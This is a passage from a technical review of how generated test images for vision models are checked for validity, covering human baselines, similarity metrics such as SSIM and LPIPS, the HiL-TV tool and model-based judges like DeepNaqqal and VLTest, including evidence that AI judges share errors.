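Shen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the human testing. Four kinds of noise had much the same effect on people as one another, and so did five kinds of blur, so a tester could run the experiment with one kind from each group and reuse the results for the rest. To find such groups, they suggest showing people pairs of pictures and asking whether the corruption is the same, which they estimate takes about 5 minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours for a full experiment. Models still need to be tested on every kind, because most did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise even though people responded to the two alike.

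### When models see more than people

If models can recognise things that people can't, people may be the wrong standard. Evidence that models can do this has grown since 2024. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people in a laboratory on pictures with six artificial distortions, such as stickers pasted over the object or a mosaic made of other photographs. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and did much better on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. But people did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

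The participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, so a very brief glimpse can't explain the result. The pictures also contained information that even good models had missed. After training on the same distortions, one model's accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent with stickers and from 45.2 to 80.6 percent with mosaics. Li and colleagues suspect that models partly rely on the background. If stickers hide a bird completely, a model may still answer "bird" because of the sky around it.

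Hu and colleagues can accept all this because they treat human performance as a minimum. A model may do better than people, and their requirements don't cover pictures that people can't recognise. But a developer who wants a system to see better than a driver in bad conditions will need another source of correct answers for images altered beyond the range people tolerate. For photographs with added noise or stickers, the developer can use the original label, since they know what was in the picture before the change.

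Models and people with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured how much models and people fail on the same images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A leading model scored 0.28. Blurring the images first raised this to 0.37, probably because the model could no longer use fine detail that people miss at a glance. Even then, many of its errors were on images that people got right, and a human baseline is useful for finding those errors.

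On other visual tasks, people are still well ahead. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine scattered cues into a whole. Two people recognised 67 percent of its 60 hidden targets, while GPT-5.5 and two other models that take images and text recognised 18 to 30 percent. But on one family of tasks in the wider benchmark, the best model scored 88 percent and the human average was 71 percent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave leading models questions that people find easy, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers.

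Models of this kind also remain sensitive to ordinary distortions. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), strong zoom blur lowered the score of one such model, InternVL3.5-8B, by 12.3 percentage points on a set of exam questions with pictures. Blur that leaves a car recognisable can make the small print on a diagram unreadable, so a tester would have to give people the same blurred questions to find out how much of the drop is due to the model.

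## The view that image-similarity scores can replace human checks

Hu and colleagues needed about 2,000 people to find the human-tolerated range for eight transformations, and a limit based on averages can still be wrong for a particular photograph. Some testers prefer to check each image separately, without human judges. They compute an image-similarity score between the changed image and its seed, and discard the changed image if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

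The main argument for replacing human checks with image-similarity scores is that it saves labour. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, describe a company, SmartInside AI, that made 7,623 pictures of power-grid equipment in artificial snow, rain and fog. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need 21 hours to check them all, and would have to start again whenever the generator changed. A computer can score them unattended, and it gives the same picture the same score every time. Scoring each picture also lets the tester keep heavy-snow pictures that show the equipment clearly, rather than rule out heavy snow altogether because it often hides the equipment.

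This only works if the score separates the pictures people would accept from the ones they would reject.

### Pixel error and PSNR

The simplest scores compare pixels. The mean squared error (MSE) takes the difference between the two images at each pixel, squares it, and averages the results. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

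A higher PSNR means a smaller error. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024), a thesis from the same project, gives 30 decibels as the usual benchmark for good quality. At that level, the MSE is 65, so a typical pixel is off by about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

MSE and PSNR do not measure the pattern of the errors. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered a photograph of a boat in five ways and adjusted each copy to have an MSE of 210, which is a PSNR of 24.9 decibels. In one copy, every pixel value is shifted by the same amount, which hardly harms the picture. Others are blurred or heavily compressed and have permanently lost detail. Any threshold on MSE or PSNR would give all five copies the same result.

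### SSIM

Wang and colleagues designed the structural similarity index, or SSIM, to tell such copies apart. It takes a small window at the same place in both images, x and y, and compares three things:

brightness = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ_x σ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

structure = (σ_xy + C₂/2) / (σ_x σ_y + C₂/2)

Here μ is the average pixel value in the window and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the pixels vary. The covariance, σ_xy, is high when the same pixels are light, and the same pixels dark, in both windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Multiplying the three terms gives

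SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

The metric compares the two images within a window of 11 by 11 pixels that moves across the whole picture. Identical windows score 1, and a window in which light and dark have swapped places can score below zero. The image's score is the average over all positions.

A uniform shift of the boat image with an MSE of 210 changes every pixel by about 14.5. In a window with an average value of 100, brightening by that much lowers the brightness term to 0.99. The other two terms stay at 1 because adding a constant changes neither the spread of the pixel values nor their pattern. The shifted boat does score 0.99, while the blurred copy scores 0.71 and the compressed one 0.69.

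SSIM predicted people's ratings of 344 compressed photographs better than the three other measures Wang and colleagues tried. But they rated only picture quality, from "bad" to "excellent", and weren't asked what the pictures showed. SSIM also assumes that the two images line up, so if a tester shifts or rotates the seed image, each pair of windows it compares shows different parts of the scene.

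### Scores from the features of trained networks

A network trained to recognise objects turns a picture into several layers of numbers, called features, which respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. Two pictures can differ at every pixel and still have similar features.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, turned this into a distance called LPIPS. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind DeepRoad.) For images x and x′,

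d(x, x′) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_(h,w) ‖ w_l ⊙ (y_l(x)[h,w] − y_l(x′)[h,w]) ‖²

where y_l(x)[h,w] is the list of features at position (h, w) in layer l, scaled to length 1. LPIPS subtracts one image's features from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight from w_l, and squares and adds the results. It then averages over the layer's H_l × W_l positions and sums the layers.

The weights come from the answers of people who saw a patch of a photograph with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Across six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Three ready-made networks, before any weights were fitted, agreed with people 67.0 to 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for SSIM and 63.2 percent for plain pixel distance. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to stop the meaning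 of the picture from influencing the answers. That was sensible for measuring blur and colour, but a tester checking whether a label has survived needs to know whether the meaning has changed.

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) compared whole images. They generated 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category, and asked people which of two pictures was more like the third. They kept the 20,019 sets that had at least six votes, all in agreement. DreamSim combines the features of three large vision networks into one vector per image and measures the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. After slight retraining on the human votes, it picked the same picture as people 96.16 percent of the time.

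This isn't comparable with the LPIPS figures, because Fu and colleagues removed every set on which people disagreed. All three pictures in a set also came from the same category, so the votes concern pose, colour, layout and the like, and provide little evidence about whether a transformation has turned a 5 into a 3.

A test generator that searches for failures may also find images that fool a network-based score. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that scores from vision networks trained to resist deliberate tampering were much harder to fool than scores from ordinary ones. Further tuning these networks on DreamSim's human votes made them only slightly more accurate on untampered images. Other networks tuned on the same votes matched the best single-network version of DreamSim.

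The network that computes the similarity score should not be the one under test. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that search for pictures by comparing features. They altered images in 50 ways and measured how far each alteration moved an image's features in those same two systems. This distance is useful for describing how a system responds to an alteration. Using it to filter test images would repeat the mistake of DeepTest's second filter, because it would discard the images that the system handles worst. De Silva and colleagues used a separate model to rate how realistic the images were.

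### Fitting a threshold

None of these scores comes with a threshold that separates acceptable images from unacceptable ones. To find one, a tester asks people to check a small set of seed images paired with their changed versions, then looks for the threshold that best reproduces their judgments.

Suppose people reject four image pairs with SSIM scores of 0.35, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.66, and accept four with scores of 0.48, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.71, such as 0.70, classifies seven of the eight correctly and wrongly rejects only the pair at 0.48. No threshold does better, but the choice within that range could matter a good deal for the next thousand pairs. Ghobari and colleagues fit thresholds in the same way with many more pairs, trying every value in steps of 0.001 and keeping the most accurate.

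The most accurate threshold isn't always the most useful. If people accept 80 percent of the pairs, a threshold that filters out nothing is still 80 percent accurate. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a tester may prefer losing ten good images to investigating one false alarm.

### HiL-TV: thirteen scores and a person

HiL-TV, short for human-in-the-loop test input validator, replaces the single threshold with a small classifier. The tool computes thirteen scores for each pair of original and changed images, including MSE, PSNR, SSIM and the VIF score that Hu and colleagues used. The classifier learns from these scores alone to predict whether people would call the pair valid, meaning that the changed image is an acceptable alteration of the original.

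In HiL-TV, people first check a random share of the pairs, and the classifier trains on their verdicts. The classifier then gives each remaining pair a verdict and a confidence score. HiL-TV accepts the verdict if the confidence is at least α, a threshold set by the tester. It sends up to β of the undecided pairs, chosen at random, to a person. It then retrains the classifier on all the pairs decided so far and starts another round, until no undecided pairs are left.

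Retraining takes almost no time because the classifier is simple, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. But the classifier is retrained on everything decided so far, including its own accepted verdicts, so a confident mistake in an early round becomes training data for later ones.

### The power-grid pictures and the public set

SmartInside AI sells software that looks for faults in equipment such as power lines. It had 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in the Canadian climate. An image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, added snow, rain and fog to each photograph at three strengths.

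Two people from outside the research team compared the edited pictures with the originals. They rejected pictures that had lost important parts of the equipment, looked badly distorted or unnaturally lit, or contained objects that the editing model had invented. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.69), and Ghobari and colleagues dropped the pictures on which they disagreed, about 13 percent according to the text and 15 percent according to the totals. Experts at the company then checked whether the remaining pictures still showed the same defects, such as a cracked insulator. That left 6,493 pairs, of which 54.2 percent were valid. Nearly half of the pictures would have been useless or misleading as tests, which is a strong reason to filter them somehow.

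The public set consists of 1,574 image pairs from the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hu and colleagues, with changes in brightness, contrast, frost and JPEG compression. A pair counts as valid if most people gave the same answer, "car" or "not car", for both images. By that rule, 80.7 percent of the pairs were valid.

### Accuracy and human effort

On average, HiL-TV's verdicts were correct 97.0 percent of the time. Of the images it accepted, 96.7 percent were valid (precision), and it accepted 99.5 percent of the valid images (recall). These averages cover both datasets and three levels of human effort, with people checking 25, 50 or 75 percent of the images.

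Using thirteen scores instead of one, with no further human checks, raised accuracy by 4.6 percent over a VIF threshold. The gain was 15.0 percent over a threshold on the score that Riccio and Tonella used, which comes from a network trained to redraw the original images. Ghobari and colleagues think that this baseline did badly on the power-grid pictures because they had not adapted the network's design to them. Sending uncertain pairs to people, known as active learning, added another 7.5 percent. Part of that gain comes from people taking over difficult images that the classifier would otherwise have had to judge. (The paper's headline gain of 12.9 percent seems to add this 7.5 to the 5.4 percent gain in precision. With the gain in accuracy, the total would be 12.1.)

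At 96.7 percent precision, 33 of every 1,000 accepted images are invalid. A small share of invalid images can cause a large share of the reported failures, as with DeepHunter's mutants. But without a filter, 458 of every 1,000 power-grid images would be invalid.

In a separate experiment, Ghobari and colleagues ran 720 combinations of settings on each dataset to see how much human work a given accuracy requires. These were the cheapest ways to reach 96 and 99 percent:

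| Images | Classifier | Checked at the start | α | β | Checked by people in total | Accuracy | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Support vector machine | 10% | 0.80 | 8% | 19.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Power grid | Random forest | 10% | 0.95 | 1% | 43.0% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Public | Random forest | 15% | 0.85 | 3% | 48.8% | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| Public | Random forest | 15% | 0.95 | 8% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 94.4% |

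(β is a share of the pairs not checked at the start.)

The published accuracy covers the whole dataset and counts the images that people checked as correct. The last column excludes those images. To reach 99 percent accuracy on the public set, people had to check more than four fifths of the images, and the classifier still got about one in eighteen of the rest wrong.

On the power-grid set, checking 1,266 of the 6,493 images was enough to sort them all with about 260 mistakes. That is less checking than SmartInside AI was willing to do, since it would accept checking up to 40 percent of the images for 96 percent accuracy and up to 60 percent for 99 percent. On the public set, no setting met either limit.

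The program simulated the human checks by looking up recorded verdicts. Real people would sometimes misjudge pictures, especially the doubtful ones that HiL-TV sends them. The power-grid set also omits the pictures on which the two labellers disagreed, which were probably the hardest to classify.

### Which scores matched people's verdicts

Ghobari and colleagues also measured the correlation between each score and the verdicts, where 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

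| Score | What it compares | Power grid | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Features from a trained network | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| VIF | Information a viewer could extract | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Classifier perceptual loss | Features from a trained network | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| PSNR | Pixel error, logarithmic | 0.47 | 0.03 |
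| Texture similarity index | Texture statistics | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| Semantic segmentation score | How a trained network divides the scene into parts | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| Wasserstein score | Effort of turning one set of pixel values into the other | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| MSE | Pixel error | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Histogram intersection | Overlap in the counts of pixel values | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Histogram correlation | Correlation of those counts | 0.16 | −0.17 |
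| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Distributions of pixel values | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction error | How badly a network trained on the originals redraws the new image | 0.02 | −0.09 |

Cosine similarity, the best score for the power-grid pictures, was useless on the public set. No score did well there, perhaps because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Only classifier perceptual loss, which resembles LPIPS without the human-fitted weights, did better than 0.2 on both sets. Negative figures are normal for scores that measure difference, but Ghobari defines the texture index as a similarity, so its −0.42 is odd.

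The correlations are a poor guide to how well a threshold would work, because correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. PSNR is MSE on another scale, so a threshold on one can accept exactly the same images as a threshold on the other. Yet PSNR has a correlation of 0.47 with the verdicts, while MSE has a correlation of −0.23.

Among the five leading scores for the power grid, cosine similarity and VIF were nearly interchangeable (correlation 0.93), so the thesis dropped VIF. It treated the other pairs as distinct, although SSIM also overlapped a good deal with VIF (correlation 0.76) and with classifier perceptual loss (correlation −0.76).

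### An acceptable alteration and an unchanged label

An acceptable alteration of an image usually keeps the original label, but acceptability and label preservation are different criteria. To count as valid, a power-grid image had to look natural and keep both the equipment and any defects. For software that detects faults, only the defects determine the label. An image with strange lighting in which a crack was still visible would be rejected even though its label was unchanged, and the tester would lose a usable test.

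Accepting an image whose label has changed is a worse mistake than rejecting one whose label still holds. The two labellers did not know enough about power lines to tell whether a defect had survived, so the company's experts had to look at every picture the labellers had passed. An editing model could erase a small crack while barely changing the average SSIM, since most of the windows that SSIM compares would stay the same. None of the thirteen scores takes the label as an input, so human verdicts are needed to establish any link between a score and label preservation.

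In the public set, "valid" is closer to label preservation, but only for the choice between "car" and "not car", so a cat that came out looking like a dog would still be "not car". Riccio and Tonella's reconstruction error is further from label preservation because it does not compare the changed image with its seed. It can miss a 5 that has become a neat 3, since the result still looks like a digit. They found that automated validators accepted 84 percent of generated inputs, but that the inputs did not always keep their expected label.

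Similarity thresholds suit some other tasks better. *PixVerve* (2026) describes a collection of photographs enlarged to 100 megapixels for training image generators. A program shrinks each enlarged photograph to its original size, compares it with the original using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and discards the enlargement if the result misses any of the three thresholds. A large difference is an error in this case because the two pictures should match, whereas a tester who adds fog wants them to differ.

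### Moving a threshold to other images

According to Ghobari and colleagues, thresholds do not carry over from one dataset to another, so people have to check part of every new set even if the tester uses a single score. This is partly because image sizes differ. An SSIM window covers 12 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than a thousandth of a power-grid picture, so the same score can describe half a car in one and a few centimetres of cable in the other. Hu and colleagues measured limits with VIF and also found different values for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A tester who used the ImageNet limit for both would accept many CIFAR-10 pictures that people can't reliably recognise.

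The results also depend on how people's answers are turned into verdicts of valid or invalid. Ghobari's thesis and the later paper both use car pictures from Hu and colleagues, but the thesis lists 1,273 pairs, 16.4 percent of them valid, while the later paper lists 1,574 pairs, 80.7 percent of them valid. The correlation for classifier perceptual loss changes from 0.16 in the thesis to −0.28 in the later paper. A threshold fitted to one version could easily do worse than guessing on the other.

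Testers still use such scores. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists SSIM and pixel distances alongside manual inspection as ways to check generated images. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried several scores and chose kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the features of a whole set of changed images with those of the originals. Each combination of settings, such as slight blur with strong contrast, therefore gets a single score. A threshold on that score works like a bound on the settings and can't identify individual images that the blur has ruined.

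Arif and colleagues looked at examples from one of their datasets and judged that images were generally valid up to a KID of about 0.06. In another dataset, combinations with equal scores produced both recognisable and unrecognisable images, and some images with worse scores were easier to identify than others with better scores. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to someone who knows the application.

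People who generate images for other purposes also combine similarity scores with human checks. In *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025), the researchers set similarity thresholds for each dataset by looking at the images, and a person reviews the flagged ones.

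## The view that a trained model can judge whether the answer survived

Image-similarity scores don't measure what a picture means, which determines whether a changed picture of a 5 still shows a 5. HiL-TV's classifier shares this weakness because it uses only those scores. A network that recognises digits can at least tell a 5 from a 3, even when they differ by only a few pixels. Some testers therefore use an automated judge, a trained model that examines the changed image itself and decides whether it is valid or keeps its label.

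### DeepNaqqal: learning from people's verdicts

Maryam and colleagues (2026) train DeepNaqqal on images that five test generators made and a classifier apparently misclassified. Humans judged each image "valid" or "invalid".

DeepNaqqal first sets aside 30 percent of the images for testing, with the same mix of generators and verdicts as in the rest. Some groups are small, such as the invalid images from one generator, so it adds slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies to them. It keeps a copy only if the classifier still returns something other than the expected label, because the finished judge will only be given such images. It then takes a network that can already recognise objects, replaces the last layer with one that returns "valid" or "invalid", and trains only the new layer. It repeats the training on eight different splits of the data and keeps the most accurate version.

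Maryam and colleagues compared DeepNaqqal with six other judges. DAIV and SelfOracle reject an image if its reconstruction error, one of HiL-TV's thirteen scores, is too high. DeepSVDD draws a sphere around the features of ordinary images and rejects any image whose features fall outside it. The other three, LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, are general-purpose models that received the image and a description of what counts as valid. Adding labelled examples made these three models worse, because they tended to repeat the examples' labels.

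The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

| Judge | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |

(The text of the paper puts DeepNaqqal's lead over DeepSVDD on house numbers at 0.8 percent, but its own table shows 6.7 percentage points.)

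DeepNaqqal came first on all three sets, but the photographs are a weak test. Two of the four generators used for them produced only valid images, so a judge that accepted everything would score 100 percent on half of the set. The digits are a better test of the general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 rejected almost three quarters of the handwritten digits from the DLFuzz generator, although people had accepted all of them. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better.

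### New generators and fewer labels

A tester will often want to use a judge on images from a generator that did not exist when the judge was trained. To simulate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all but one of the generators and tested it on the remaining one. Its average accuracy was 96.0 percent for handwritten digits, 81.9 percent for house numbers and 92.9 percent for photographs.

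Some of the results behind these averages are weak. DeepNaqqal judged DeepXplore's handwritten digits with 98.0 percent accuracy after training on other digits from DeepXplore, but with only 84.3 percent after training on output from the other generators. On DLFuzz's house numbers, DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD all scored exactly 95.9 percent, probably because all three accepted every image. DeepNaqqal scored 84.9 percent, so a tester would have done better by accepting every image.

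DeepNaqqal needs few labels. When trained on a tenth of the data, at most about 35 images per set, its best version lost 1.4 percentage points on handwritten digits, 3.3 on house numbers and 2.8 on photographs. However, all the original digits were 5s and all the original photographs showed pizza, so the results don't show whether a judge trained on altered 5s can also judge altered 8s.

DeepNaqqal predicts whether a test image is valid, not whether it has kept the seed's label. It receives neither the seed image nor its label, so it will probably accept a 5 that has become a neat 3, or a pizza that has become another recognisable object.

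### VLTest: comparing the changed input with its seed

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a judge that addresses label preservation directly. The tool, VLTest, tests vision-language models, which take an image and a text and return an answer. The models had to decide whether a caption matches a photograph, decide whether a statement about two photographs is true, or answer a question about a photograph. VLTest changes the image, the text or both. A result is a candidate failure if the model's answer is no longer one of the accepted answers for the seed.

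The judge is itself a vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick. It checks each candidate in two separate calls:

1. It receives the seed, the seed's known answer and the changed input. It returns "preserved" if the known answer still holds, "changed" if the correct answer is now different, "invalid" if the input makes no sense for the task, or "abstain".
2. It receives the same material along with the tested model's output, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain".

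VLTest confirms a failure only if the first call returns "preserved" and the second returns "incorrect".

The first call leaves out the tested model's output so that it can't influence the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a model called some brown doughnuts yellow after VLTest had shifted their shading and reworded the question. A judge shown the answer "yellow" might be more likely to decide that the doughnuts were no longer brown, and VLTest would then discard a real failure. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the known answer may have the opposite effect and make the judge return "preserved" too readily.

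In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 candidates, or 81.7 percent. It found that the correct answer had changed for another 14.8 percent. A further 2.1 percent were invalid or led the judge to abstain, and 1.4 percent had outputs that were right but worded differently from the accepted answers. When VLTest changed only the image, the judge confirmed 86.3 to 91.6 percent of the candidates, depending on the task and model. Counting every changed answer as a failure would therefore have overstated the number of failures, even though VLTest had already used similarity scores and other filters to remove many unsuitable variants.

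Changing the image and the text together can change the answer even when each change alone preserves it. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a very dark blue coat, with the caption "a man in a dark coat". Making the coat slightly lighter leaves the caption true, and changing the caption to "a man in a black coat" might be acceptable for the original photograph. But together the two changes make the caption wrong. According to the judge's verdicts, this happened in 8.3 percent of the joint candidates.

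VLTest therefore checks both the joint input and each change on its own. It reports a joint failure only if the tested model handles both single changes correctly. The checks rejected 22.5 percent of the 110,152 joint candidates. Checking the joint input accounted for 19.7 percentage points, and checking the single changes accounted for the other 2.8.

### How often VLTest's judge was wrong

Nine graduate students who had not written the paper checked samples of the judge's verdicts. Like the judge, they decided on the correct answer before seeing the model's output. For VLTest's default method, they agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 percent of the reported failures, depending on the task and type of failure. These figures are rough because the samples were small. For joint failures on statements about two photographs, for example, the estimate is 89.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval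 of 75.2 to 97.1.

The students found that the judge sometimes missed a change in the correct answer and sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of its wording. Some joint failures were ambiguous, or the judge had wrongly attributed them to the combination of changes.

The judge's verdicts also contradicted each other. In 2.8 percent of the joint candidates, the judge returned "preserved" for a single change and then marked the model's answer incorrect, although the model had given the seed's accepted answer. VLTest rejects such candidates, and the students agreed with 85 to 90 percent of the rejections they checked. The first verdict was therefore usually the mistaken one, which fits the suspicion that the judge returns "preserved" too often. Such a contradiction can appear only when the model repeats the old answer, so a mistaken "preserved" causes a false alarm when the model gives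 a new one.

### Errors that the judge and the tested model share

Suppose an alteration leaves a 5 readable to people but makes both the tested model and the judge classify it as a 3. The judge returns "changed", and the tester discards a real failure as a false alarm. Hiding the tested model's output from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the judge makes the same mistake without it. The judge's precision won't reveal the problem either, because it is the share of confirmed failures that are real, which excludes discarded failures.

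Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common. When one model judged another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

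Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any of the models they tested. This is sensible but may not help much, because Kim and colleagues found that, on the same leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

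Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

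Most of this evidence comes from text, and it's unclear how far it applies to judging altered images. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of images, suggests that asking the same judge again won't help much. It gave vision-language models pictures of tangled paths to follow, showing each picture three times. When a model failed on the same picture in two runs, it gave exactly the same wrong sequence of colours 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model.

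People and vision models share fewer errors than vision models share with each other. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between human and model errors on distorted pictures at 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 would be complete agreement. A small human check is therefore more likely than another model to expose a mistake that models share.

### Real failures that the judge discards

Measuring how many real failures a judge discards requires checking its rejections. Duan and colleagues had students check 200 rejected joint candidates, and the students agreed with 85 to 95 percent of the rejections in each group. If that holds for all 24,762 rejections, the judge discarded roughly 1,200 to 3,700 joint failures, a small loss compared with the 85,390 it reported. But the image filter had already removed about 9 percent of the image variants that kept their answer, and it is unknown how many failures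 those would have caused.

A judge can also have high precision and still reject many good images. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the scenery in simulated driving images and needed the road to keep its shape. Their judge, a network that marks which pixels belong to the road, accepts a changed image if its road matches the original road with a score of at least 0.9. For a steering model, this check is closer to label preservation than a general question about validity is, since the shape of the road largely determines the steering angle.

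People compared 108 pairs of images, half of which the judge had accepted. In 87 pairs, at least two thirds of them agreed on whether the road was the same:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 48 | 3 |
| **Judge rejects** | 16 | 20 |

Only 3 of the 51 accepted images were bad, but 16 of the 36 rejected ones were good. Baresi and colleagues consider a wrong rejection less serious because the tester can make another image. That is true if the rejections are random, but evening light may make the road hard to find for both the judge and the steering model. The judge would then discard the images most likely to expose the steering model's errors, as DeepTest's second filter can.

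In *AutoMT*, automatic checks that rely on vision-language models rejected more than half of the tests. The licensed drivers rated only tests that had passed, so their ratings can't show how many of the rejected tests were usable.

How accurate a judge appears also depends on which images people use to check it. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people accepted 99.7 percent of a random sample of generated images, but only 82.7 percent of a sample of images that the classifier had got wrong. A judge that accepted every image would look nearly perfect on the first sample and much worse on the second, which more closely resembles a list of reported failures.

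Once a tester has measured a judge's errors on suitable images, the total can be corrected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version of such a correction,

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

where p is the share of candidates that are real failures, q is the share that the judge confirms, a is the share of real failures that it confirms, and b is the share of false alarms that it wrongly confirms. If a judge confirms 80 percent of the candidates, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, then p = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86 percent. The correction improves the count, but the tester still can't tell which individual failures are real.

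A model's judgment that a transformed image is plausible doesn't show that the original label is still correct. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) asks two vision-language models whether a driver could plausibly encounter an altered scene. A road that now bends left instead of right could be plausible, but the old steering angle would be wrong.

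### If the judge can label the image

A judge that can recognise what an altered image shows is often too expensive and slow to use in place of the tested model. A steering model has to respond many times a second on a computer in the car, whereas a judge can take several seconds per image and run in a data centre.

The judge also has an easier task than the model being tested. VLTest's judge receives the seed and its known answer, so it only has to check whether that answer still holds, while a model on the road has no labelled seed to compare with. DeepNaqqal only has to judge whether people could name the digit, without naming it itself.

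These replies are less convincing when the tested model is as capable as the judge. VLTest also tested general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, but the students' checks covered only the smaller models built for each task. The judge's precision is therefore unknown for the general-purpose models, whose errors are most likely to resemble its own.

The easier task also limits which errors the judge can find. VLTest considers an input only if the tested model's answer has changed. If the doughnuts have turned yellow and the model still answers "brown", VLTest doesn't report a failure. To catch this error, the judge would have to work out the new answer without a known one.

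## How many reported failures are false alarms

DeepTest's developers judged 2.1 percent of its reported failures to be false alarms, and VLTest's judge did not confirm 18.3 percent of its candidates. Some other test generators have much higher false alarm rates when outsiders label their images. For example, fewer than one in ten of the failures Sinvad reported on pictures of house numbers were real.

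### Five generators on three kinds of image

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every seed image showed a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Each generator had to produce 100 digits, 100 house numbers and 20 photographs that the classifier no longer gave the seed's label. Two people then said what each image showed, out of 220 who took part.

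DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of the seed image. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test a single classifier against the seed's label, instead of looking for disagreements among several classifiers. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model to redraw the whole image. Sinvad adds random numbers to the compressed code from which the model draws, while Feature Perturbations alters the output of the model's first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline of curves and moves their control points. Riccio and Tonella did not run it on photographs because they found no suitable outline for them.

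An image is a real failure if people can recognise it and still give it the seed's label. The table's percentages are the share of valid images that kept their label. The numbers in brackets are the real failures among the images on which both people agreed about validity, calculated from the published percentages.

| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
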